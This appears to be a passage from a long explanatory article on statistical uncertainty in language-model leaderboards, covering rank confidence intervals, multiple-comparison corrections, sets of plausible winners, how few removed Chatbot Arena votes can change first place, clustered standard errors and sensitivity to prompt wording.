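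Tests of whether other models are better than Maverick give p-values of 0.0056 for o3 and 0.206 for Grok 3. Only the o3 result is significant, so Maverick's best rank is 2. The test against Flash does not show that Flash is worse, so Maverick's worst rank remains 4.

Flash also gets 2–4, because o3 is better but Grok 3, at 0.018, misses the second threshold of 0.0125. Grok 3 itself gets 1–4.

On this short list, the corrected tests give narrower intervals than the rank spread for o3 (1–2 instead of 1–3) and Maverick (2–4 instead of 1–4). The correction becomes stricter with more models. In the full list of 45, o3 is compared with 44 others. The tests against 38 clearly worse models pass first, which leaves six tests and a threshold of 0.025/6, or 0.0042. Maverick's p-value of 0.0056 is now too high, and o3's interval extends down to rank 7, as in its rank spread.

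Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals are identical to the rank spread for 23 of the 45 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. Most differences are only a rank or two. Claude Sonnet 4 has one of the larger differences, with a rank spread of 27–32 and a corrected interval of 25–35. On this dataset, the rank spread is a reasonable approximation, but it comes with no guarantee.

### Why resampling the ranks can fail

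Bootstrapping is a simpler way to get intervals for ranks, but it can be unreliable when models are tied. The method is to draw bootstrap samples, rank the models in each one, and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were exactly tied, compared with 98% for intervals from corrected tests. Without ties, the bootstrap intervals also reached 98%.

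The bootstrap treats the observed gaps between models as real. Suppose ten models are equally good and one comes last by chance. Every resample is drawn from the data that put it last, so it almost never reaches first place, and its interval wrongly leaves out the top ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini use a demanding standard, under which an interval is correct only if it includes every rank that the tied models share. Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause much the same problem and are common at the top of a leaderboard.

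Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains reduces this problem because the added noise makes the observed gaps matter less. Xu and colleagues therefore drew 268 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. These shares are not the probabilities that each entry is truly the best. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals of 1–6. Xu and colleagues then grouped entries whose intervals share a rank, which put 13 entries in the top tier with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals. This method is proven to recover the true tiers only as the number of tasks grows very large, and the proof assumes clear gaps between tiers.

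### Intervals for all models at once

The 95% guarantee on the intervals for o3 and Maverick above applies to each model separately. On a board of 427 models, about 21 such intervals could be wrong, and a reader looking for surprising ranks is likely to find them. Neuhof and Benjamini address this in a second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026). Jointly valid intervals, which have a 95% probability of all being correct, remain valid for any rows the reader picks out afterwards.

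Valid intervals can be obtained by applying Holm's correction once to all ordered pairs. Four models form 12 ordered pairs, since each pair can be tested in both directions. The first threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and o3 over Flash passes easily. The second is 0.05/11, or 0.0045, and o3 over Maverick fails because its p-value is 0.0056, so o3 over Flash is the only significant difference. The resulting intervals are 1–3 for o3, 2–4 for Flash and 1–4 for the other two, which happen to match the rank spreads.

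Arena could also keep its formula and widen the score intervals. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) proves that if score intervals are jointly valid at 95%, the set of rankings compatible with them contains the true ranking at least 95% of the time. A simple way to make 427 intervals jointly valid is to extend each one to 3.85 standard errors instead of 1.96, which nearly doubles the margins. In the late-November table, the interval for first-placed Gemini 4 Carbon overlaps those of three other models in the top ten. With the wider margins, it would overlap all nine. This method widens the intervals more than necessary, but a reader can apply it using only the published table.

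All these guarantees assume that someone checks the results once, after a planned amount of data, but leaderboards update constantly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions. With Holm's correction over all ordered pairs, a single planned check gave a false ranking in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the test. When they checked 200 times during each run, at least one check gave a false ranking in 30% or 51% of runs.

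Their alternative works like a series of bets. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed share of the current capital that the first model will outscore the second on the next question. If the first model is no better, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With four models and a simple correction for the 12 ordered pairs, the capital must reach 240 units (12/0.05) before we can conclude that the first model is better. A gambler who bets a quarter of the capital each time would get there after 25 straight wins, or more slowly with some losses.

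Khosravi and Huo's full method tests whole orderings of the models and made an error in 1.6% of the monitored runs. On stored results for the top 20 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the method confirmed half of the 190 pairwise orders by the halfway point. It requires every model to answer the same questions, so it does not apply to arena votes. Khosravi and Huo credit Gu and colleagues with a version for arena votes.

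### The set of plausible winners

Someone who wants only the best model does not need the order of the rest. "Multiple comparisons with the best" is a family of methods that produce a set of models, each of which could be the best. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) traces early work on such sets to 1965.

A simple version starts with every model in the set and removes any model that some other model significantly beats. Removing the true best model is the only error that matters. That model has *M* − 1 opponents, so testing each comparison at 0.05/(*M* − 1) keeps the chance of this error below 5% without correcting for all the other pairs. With four models, the threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Flash and Maverick both lose to o3 at this threshold and drop out. Grok 3 stays because its p-value of 0.047 is above the threshold, so the plausible winners are o3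 and Grok 3. The jointly valid rank intervals could not exclude Maverick from first place, because they were corrected for errors everywhere in the ranking.

When all models answer the same questions, a paired bootstrap can set the threshold more precisely. It resamples the questions and keeps all the models' results on each question together.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies this method to six tasks with data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of downloadable models. When the prompts were resampled, the reported winner was the true best model only 0 to 58% of the time. The 95% sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models and included the true best model at least 95% of the time. The paper also uses fully synthetic data, and its study of Chatbot Arena is a simulation, not an analysis of real votes.

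The range of 0 to 58% therefore applies to leaderboards built to resemble the real one and is not the error rate of a real table. It also doesn't measure how much accuracy a buyer loses by choosing the wrong model. If 35 models are almost equally good, the true best will often lose to one of the others, but a buyer who picks the reported winner gives up very little accuracy. The size of the set is more useful because it is the number of models the buyer still has to compare on price, speed or their own tests.

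### SWE-Duel: eleven competitors and fifty matches

The ranking in *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) shows how little a small tournament can settle. Each competitor is a language model combined with a harness, the software that lets it read files and run commands. In each turn, one competitor adds a feature to a real program and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the change without being told that there is a bug, and wins the turn if its revised version passes all the tests. A match has 30 turns. Ten competitors each played all the others once, and an eleventh joined late for five matches, making 50 matches and 1,500 turns.

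The Bradley–Terry scores use only whether each match was a win, a loss or a draw, so fifty results have to determine the strengths of eleven competitors. On the scale Minn and colleagues use, a competitor whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance of winning a match.

| Place | Competitor | Score | Lead over the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI | +2.82 | 0.36 |
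| 2 | Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent | +2.46 | 0.33 |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 with mini-swe-agent | +2.13 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Kimi K2.7 Code | +1.82 | 0.32 |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.50 | 0.31 |
| 6 | GLM 5.2 | +1.19 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Qwen 3.7 Max | +0.49 | 1.90 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | −1.41 | 1.19 |
| 9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | −2.60 | 1.26 |
| 10 | MiniMax M3 | −3.86 | 0.69 |
| 11 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.55 | |

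No competitor in this table has a statistically significant lead over the next. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a match gives the most information when both sides have an even chance. Even if all ten of a competitor's matches were like that, the lead over a neighbour would have a standard error of about 0.85, so it would need to exceed 1.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the lead of 1.90 between places 7 and 8 is that large. But these two competitors played many one-sided matches, which raises the standard error of their difference to about 1.5, so the lead is only 1.3 standard errors. These rough figures count draws as ordinary results, but allowing for draws would not make any of the ten leads significant.

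Minn and colleagues describe the first six competitors as a broad leading group. By the same rough calculation, Qwen, in seventh place, also belongs in the set of plausible winners. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI leads Qwen by 2.33, with a standard error of about 1.3. The one-sided p-value is about 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.005 (0.05 divided by ten opponents).

The evidence for ranking Kimi above DeepSeek is thin. Kimi ranks higher because it lost two matches and DeepSeek lost three, but DeepSeek hid bugs more successfully (18.5% of turns against 15.6%) and repaired bugs more often (91.9% against 90.4%). Minn and colleagues note that the two models' intervals overlap. They estimated the intervals by resampling whole matches, which accounts for the correlation between turns in a match. However, every opponent faces the same set of bugs from a given competitor, so the matches are not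 fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro left the order of the other ten models unchanged (Kendall's tau of 1). This is weak evidence of stability, because both calculations used the same 45 matches among those ten. A test of repeatability would need new matches, preferably with new bugs.

### Which interval to report

The four-model example gives a different answer for each kind of report:

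| Model | Interval per model | Intervals for all models at once | Plausible winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1–2 | 1–3 | Yes |
| Grok 3 (preview) | 1–4 | 1–4 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 2–4 | 1–4 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–4 | 2–4 | No |

A separate interval for each model suits a reader who chose a model before looking at the table. A company that already uses Maverick, for example, can report its rank as 2–4. A journalist who scans 427 rows for the most surprising result cannot use the same kind of interval, because that search is more likely to pick models whose intervals are wrong.

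A public leaderboard should give intervals that are valid for all models at once, because its operator cannot know which models readers will look at. Claims about several models, such as "these three are better than those five", also need such intervals. If the leaderboard updates as votes or results come in, the intervals also need to remain valid under repeated checking.

For a purchase, the set of plausible winners is usually the most useful, because the whole 5% error allowance applies to the buyer's question of which model is best. A buyer who wants a shortlist of five, for example, can ask for a larger set. The *csranks* software (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) finds every candidate that cannot be ruled out of the top five, which gives at least five candidates and typically more. If the buyer also wants to quote the winner's score, the ordinary interval is too optimistic,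 for the reason given at the start. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) provides intervals that account for the selection of the winner.

The number of comparisons has to include all the models someone looked at, even if they test only first place against second after seeing the table. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five models on four benchmarks, which makes 40 pairwise comparisons. For one close pair on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, an approximate test gave p = 0.049 and an exact test gave p = 0.054. The choice of test decides whether that difference is significant at 5%, but only if one ignores the other 39 comparisons. Holm's correction starts with a threshold of 0.05/40, or 0.00125, and both p-values are far above it.

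## Testing whether a few votes decide the order

The intervals discussed so far show how much a ranking could change by chance. The bootstrap, for instance, leaves out votes at random, so it doesn't tend to hurt one model more than another. A harsher test looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order.

Suppose model A wins 520 of 1,000 votes against model B. Removing 41 of A's wins leaves A with 479 and B with 480, so B takes the lead. Removing 41 votes at random would reverse the order only if all 41 were wins for A, which has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening.

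Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed this test for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They were mainly concerned that the people a policy affects are never exactly the people in the study, because some data are missing for reasons other than chance and the policy may apply in another place or year. A small difference of this kind could overturn a conclusion that rests on a few data points. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, a single observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about language models, because the tasks behind a ranking are not a random sample of users' future tasks.

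### How the search works

Nobody can check every possible set of votes. According to MIT News' *Study*, there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Huang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use an approximation instead. They fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, then estimate how removing each vote would change the gap between two models, A and B:

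change in (θ_A − θ_B) ≈ −cᵀ H⁻¹ x (y − p)

Here x is the vote's row in the regression, y is its result and p is the predicted chance that the first model wins. H is the same matrix as in the sandwich formula. The vector c has +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other model, so multiplying it by the model scores gives the gap between A and B.

Upsets have more influence on a score because of the term y − p. If a model leads an opponent by 400 points, p is 0.91, so a loss to that opponent has a weight of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. If the model has 1,000 decisive votes, nearly all against equals, and the other scores stay fixed, removing one loss to the weaker opponent raises its score by about 0.6 points. Removing one loss to an equal raises it by about 0.35.

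The program sorts the votes by how much it estimates that removing each one would shrink A's lead over B, then adds up the estimates from the largest down until the total exceeds the lead. It removes those votes, which can include votes that involve neither A nor B, and fits the scores again. To test first place, it compares the leader with each of the other models, starting with the closest, and stops at the first reversal. Huang and colleagues checked about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer.

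If the test reports that removing certain votes flips the order, that result is certain, because the last step is an ordinary fit to the remaining votes, which anyone can repeat. A reported pass is less certain because the search can miss a set of votes that would flip the order. It adds up effects estimated one vote at a time, but several votes can have a large effect together even when none stands out alone, a problem statisticians call masking. For the same reason, a smaller set of votes than the one reported may also flip the order.

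### Results on nine datasets

Huang and colleagues found these sets of votes or games, each of which changes first place when removed.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
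| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | None | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Neither human nor model judges consistently produced the more stable ranking. On Chatbot Arena, the human-judged ranking changed after fewer removals, but on MT-bench, a set of prepared multi-turn questions, the model-judged ranking did. The basketball result shows that the problem is not specific to language models.

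In Huang and colleagues' paper, one appendix puts GPT-4-0125-preview first on Chatbot Arena, and another puts GPT-4-1106-preview first. The leader must have been 1106-preview, because the two removed votes were both losses by 0125-preview, and removing a model's losses can only raise its score. In a September 2025 draft that left out ties, 0125-preview came first, and changing the leader required removing nine of 39,716 votes. The inconsistency probably comes from that draft. If so, counting ties was enough by itself to swap the top two.

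In the two removed votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost once to Vicuna-13b (ranked 22nd) and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). One user had asked how to make Python classes installable, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer as better each time and the difference as easy for a user to see. Tamara Broderick, a co-author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

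That is possible, but the search would find votes like these even if every voter were careful. It looks for upsets, and a model that trails by 400 points should still win one comparison in eleven. The search also removes the runner-up's most damaging losses while leaving the leader's in place.

Changing the leader took far more removals on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-bench's top two models were also further apart. In the draft's data without ties, its leader won 63% of direct comparisons with the runner-up, compared with 55% on Chatbot Arena. A wider gap makes the leader harder to change. When Huang and colleagues took out all the second-placed model's votes on Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two, and without the models in places two to five, it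 took 63. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison with MT-bench how much expert judges help.

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were often just as fragile. Removing one vote, a win for Gemini Pro over Mixtral 8x7B, swapped the two models in 10th and 11th place. But changing the top three took 29 removals.

### Removing, flipping and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to two other changes. They flipped votes, turning a win into a loss, and added new ones. Their searches for the smallest change in first place covered seven of the same datasets, including these six:

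| Dataset | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Reversing the order usually takes about half as many changes if votes are flipped instead of removed, because turning one of A's wins into a loss narrows the difference by two rather than one. In the example with 520 wins against 480, 21 flips are enough to reverse the order.

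The two columns of removals show that a ranking can pass the test and may still depend on a few votes. On WebDev Arena, Huang and colleagues found 18 votes whose removal was enough to change the leader. A search that followed the route needing 179 removals would have missed this and passed the leader if it stopped after removing 1% of the votes.

Changing the leader seemed much harder by adding votes than by removing them. On Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and MT-bench, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found no set of added votes, up to 5% of the data, that changed the leader. The reason is probably a limit of their search, which seems to consider each pairing and result only once and so cannot add the same vote repeatedly. In the example, adding 41 wins for B would reverse the order, just as removing 41 of A's wins would.

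Researchers have also shown that people can rig an arena's ranking with their votes. Arena's developers have since studied defences with outside researchers, and they exclude users whose voting looks abnormal.

The overall order is much more stable than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues flipped or removed 30 Chatbot Arena votes, chosen to disturb the whole ranking of 64 models as much as possible. Flipping votes reversed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, and removing votes reversed about 6. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was about 0.985 after flips and 0.994 after removals. Thirty random changes left tau close to 1.

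### Flips between tied models

The result for Chatbot Arena is less alarming than it sounds, because an ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that the top two models were tied. This can be checked against Huang and colleagues' own experiment, in which they removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times. The leader changed in 23 of the runs.

Removing a random share α of the votes typically moves the gap between two models by √(α/(1 − α)) times its standard error, or about a tenth of a standard error when α is 1%. If removing 1% of the votes at random reverses the order 23% of the time, the lead must be only about 0.07 standard errors, far short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Removing two well-chosen votes would almost certainly reverse a lead that small, so finding that they do adds almost nothing to the information in the confidence interval.

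On the other eight datasets, the leader never changed in 100 random removals of 1% of the data. This is weak evidence of a real lead, because even a lead of a quarter of a standard error, which is far from significant, would survive about 99% of such removals.

### Flips between separated models

A flip is more informative when the confidence interval had separated the two models. But the number of votes removed is usually reported as a share of all votes, which can make a sound result look fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, the slides for their paper, Huang, Shen and colleagues call a finding questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. For two models with *n* decisive votes between them, a lead becomes significant at the 5% level when the leader has about 1.96√*n* more wins. Removing that many of the leader's wins, plus one,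 reverses the order.

| Decisive votes | Removals that reverse a barely significant lead | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 62 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | about 196 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | about 620 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,960 | 0.2% |

With more than about 38,000 votes, the 1% rule would therefore question some leads that are statistically significant.

In an arena with many models, the share is even smaller because most votes involve neither of the two models. In Arena's late-November table, Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by seven points. Carbon's score had a margin of ±10, which implies a standard error of 5.1 points. Removing one of its wins over an equal opponent would lower its score by roughly 5.1²/347, or 0.075 points, so about 90 removals would erase the lead. That is 2% of Carbon's 4,255 votes but only 0.001% of the 9.2 million on the whole board. The share of the two models' own votes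 is more informative. Here, the margins had already shown that the lead was not significant.

Broderick and colleagues point out that collecting more data does not remove this kind of sensitivity. If A truly leads B by two points, removing about 0.6% of the decisive votes between them reverses the order, however many votes there are. Detecting such a lead takes 237,000 votes, and removing about 1,400 of A's wins would still erase it. The result would be reliable for Arena's voters, but a buyer whose users differ slightly from them could see the opposite order. This matters only if the buyer cares about a two-point difference.

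Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter kind of flip, in which the lower model must overtake its neighbour and their 95% intervals must no longer overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap. Swapping the models in places 22 and 23 on Chatbot Arena took 2 removals, and separating their intervals in the new order took 19. For places 12 and 13 on WebDev Arena, the numbers were 3 and 342. In each dataset, they tested the neighbours that looked easiest to separate this way, whose intervals overlapped at the start. The experiment therefore shows how few votes can create an apparently significant lead between close models, but not how many it takes to overturn a lead that was already significant.

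WebDev Arena comes closer to that case. Huang and colleagues report that its leader was alone in first place even when bootstrap intervals were taken into account, yet removing 18 votes put another model ahead. This may have happened because the new leader had very few votes. If a search removes all of a model's losses, its Bradley–Terry score becomes unlimited, however few wins it has. Huang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in tennis by leaving out players with fewer than 20 matches. Anyone who finds such a flip should first check how many votes the new leader had and how wide its interval was.

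If the new leader has plenty of votes, the next step is to examine the removed votes. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) proves that in ordinary linear regression, removing any small share of a large sample barely moves the coefficients if the data points are independent and have no extreme values, and if the predictors do not nearly duplicate one another. The paper also re-examines two economic studies whose results were known to flip. In one, many of the removed points had outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average. In the other, the removed points came from only a few countries and years. Broderick and colleagues had argued that flips need not come from outliers, and had found that trimming outliers did not always help. But when Azar and colleagues used a regression that limits the influence of extreme values, reversing the first study's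 results took roughly two to six times as many removals.

The proof does not cover the Bradley–Terry model, and two scores that start close enough together can change places even if they barely move. An arena vote is only a win, a loss or a tie, so it cannot be extreme the way an income can, but votes can be correlated. If the removed votes come mostly from one user, one day or one repeated request, the ordinary interval was probably too narrow, and the operator should recompute it with those votes grouped.

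## Checking the ranking on other questions and other wordings

People use most benchmarks to judge how well a model will do on questions outside the benchmark. HumanEval, for example, contains 164 short programming problems. Hardly anyone needs a model to solve those particular problems, but people use the score to judge how well it will write other programs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving theory test with a published list of questions as one of the few cases in which only the test's own questions matter, since a learner doesn't need to know any others.

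The margin of error depends on whether the test questions are the only ones that matter or a sample from a larger pool. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and both would give the same answers if asked again. If only these questions matter, B is better by two points, with no uncertainty. If they are a sample, and the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so A could easily come out ahead on another hundred questions.

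Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample. A model's score on a question is *x* + ε, where *x* is its average score over many attempts at that question and ε is the luck of one attempt. The variance of its average score over *n* questions is then

(Var(*x*) + E[σ²]) / *n*

Var(*x*) measures how much *x* varies from question to question, and E[σ²] is the average variance between attempts at the same question. If only the chosen questions matter, Var(*x*) doesn't add to the uncertainty in the score. Including it treats those questions as a random sample from a larger pool, but benchmark authors seldom draw their questions at random, so that pool is partly hypothetical.

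### Questions that share a source

DROP, a reading test, asks about 16 questions on each of 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong together, so its answers are correlated, like votes from the same person. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum over groups of (sum over the group's questions of (*s* − *s̄*))²)

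Here *s* is the score on a question and *s̄* is the average over all *n* questions. Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four passages and gets 5, 5, 2 and 0 right. Its average is 60%, or 3 per passage, so the passages deviate from that average by 2, 2, −1 and −3. The squares add up to 18, and √18/20 gives a standard error of 21 percentage points, compared with 11 from the ordinary formula. This estimate is reliable only when a test has far more than four groups.

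Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
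| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. If two models' errors on DROP were independent, a lead of two points would be 3.2 standard errors by the ordinary formula but only 1.1 by the clustered one.

For a paired comparison, *s* becomes the difference between the two models' scores on the same question. The difficulty that a passage poses for both models then largely cancels out, although one model may still do better on a whole passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models, with a statistical model that uses one pooled estimate of the variation between groups. Miller's formula is safer if some passages have nearly identical questions and others do not, because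 it takes the correlations in each group directly from the data.

### MMLU with subjects as the sample

MMLU's multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini drew 100 questions from each subject, each in 100 wordings, and used stored answers from 15 models, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. They then built rank intervals from the same answers several times, changing only what counted as one observation.

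The choice does not affect the average lead of one model over another, but it can change the standard error enormously. Take an invented pair of models, with A one point ahead of B:

| One observation is | Observations | Standard deviation of A's lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 570,000 | 45 points | 0.06 | 17 |
| A wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | 1 point | 0.10 | 10 |
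| A subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | 5 points | 0.66 | 1.5 |

The real results followed this pattern. With answers as observations, the 15 models were clearly separated. With subjects as observations, their intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. With wordings as observations, they were separated again. There were more wordings than subjects, which could have explained the difference, but Neuhof and Benjamini got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with only 57 wordings. So the models' relative performance did vary more between subjects than between wordings.

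Within a subject, the choice of questions also affected the ranking more than the choice of wordings. Rank intervals were wider with a sample of 100 questions than with a sample of 100 wordings. Some subjects barely distinguished the models. In virology, nearly all of them were statistically equivalent, while clinical knowledge separated them into several groups. By Neuhof and Benjamini's criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects gave almost no information about which model was better.

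Counting every answer as independent is hard to defend, because the 100 versions of a question are not 100 separate questions. Using wordings as the sample is reasonable for someone who will ask the same questions in new words. A buyer who wants to know about subjects outside the test needs the wide intervals. Even the separated models differed only slightly. When Neuhof and Benjamini set an indifference margin of two percentage points, treating any smaller difference as none, the intervals overlapped whichever unit they used.

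### A model's rank on a new task

Adding subjects to a benchmark narrows the confidence interval for a model's average performance, but a model that ranks second in law and ninth in chemistry will still perform unevenly across subjects. Someone with a new task therefore needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the model's rank on that task.

Neuhof and Benjamini construct a prediction interval from a model's rank intervals on the existing tasks. They sort the best ranks from these intervals, sort the worst ranks separately, and cut off a share of the extremes at each end. For MMLU, they set aside ten random subjects and used the other 47. Each model's prediction interval ran from the 12th-lowest of the 47 best ranks to the 36th-lowest of the 47 worst ranks.

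That interval is guaranteed to contain the model's true rank on a new task only 45% of the time, because the method allows a 5% chance of error in the rank interval on the new task and, at this setting, a 50% chance that the task falls outside the usual range. The intervals met the guarantee for every model on the ten held-out subjects. In simulations with plenty of data per task, the same setting covered the true rank 73 to 82% of the time, so the guarantee is conservative. A 90% guarantee would allow 5% for each kind of error. With 47 subjects, the interval would then have to stretch from the best rank in any subject's interval to the worst, which could cover most of the table for a model whose rank varies widely between subjects.

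The guarantee also assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Ten subjects drawn at random from MMLU satisfy this by design, so the test checked the calculation but not the assumption. The interval would give a hospital no guarantee about summarising patient records, because that task does not come from the same distribution as MMLU's 57 subjects.

A prediction interval can be wide for different reasons. Neuhof and Benjamini also studied programs that make predictions from tables of data, and two of the best had identical prediction intervals. One had wide rank intervals on most datasets, meaning the data could not place it precisely. The other's rank was precise on some datasets and uncertain on others, with narrower intervals on tasks that involved predicting a number. A buyer should therefore check the results task by task before deciding that a model is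 unpredictable.

### The mix of topics on an arena

When two models on an arena have similar scores, one model's overall lead is roughly the average of its leads on each topic, weighted by the number of votes on each. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on coding requests and trails by 5 on writing requests. A then ranks above B only if coding makes up more than a third of the votes.

The same arithmetic applies to Gemini 4 Carbon's November lead over Argon, which was seven points overall but only one on software and IT. If software and IT supplied 30% of the votes, Carbon's lead on everything else would be about 9.6 points. Raising that share to 80% would cut the overall lead to 2.7 points, but Carbon would stay first because it leads on both groups of questions.

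This arithmetic works only if the topics do not overlap. Neuhof and Benjamini note that requests in Arena's public file of 140,000 votes often belong to several categories, so they did not rank models by topic or calculate prediction intervals for new topics. A user with access to the votes can put each request in a single category, fit the scores within each category, and weight them by how often each category comes up in their own work.

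### Sensitivity to wording

Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that small changes in wording could shift scores a great deal and reorder models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites Mizrahi and colleagues, who found significant differences in accuracy between paraphrases of the same instructions, and Voronov and colleagues, who found that no format was consistently best for all models. In one case, numbering the answer options instead of lettering them completely reversed the order of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

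Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. On multiple-choice tests, many researchers used programs that compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options and ignored its written answer. On open questions, programs looked for an answer in a set format or counted the words the model's answer shared with the reference answer. A correct answer in an unexpected form could lose marks under either method.

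To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks, each in 12 paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers by the usual rules and then again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, giving it the correct answers. For every pair of wordings, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of the models. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1. In a ranking of four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

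| Benchmark | Models compared | Average correlation, usual rules | Average correlation, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no usual rules to compare with, and its correlation was 0.81 when the judge scored the answers. For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives a correlation of 0.40 under the usual rules, while its table gives 0.59, but the judge made the ranking more stable than either figure. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. MATH also fits the explanation, because its scoring program already recognises equivalent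 formulas and the judge made no difference.

So rigid scoring caused much of the early instability, but not all of it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation for the four open models is 0.50, which means their order still changes a lot between wordings. With all seven models it rises to 0.90, probably because the commercial models are strong enough to beat the open ones in any wording. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the model was either right in all 12 wordings or wrong in all 12 for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Changing the wording often changed whether a single answer was right, even where the effects largely averaged out over a whole test.

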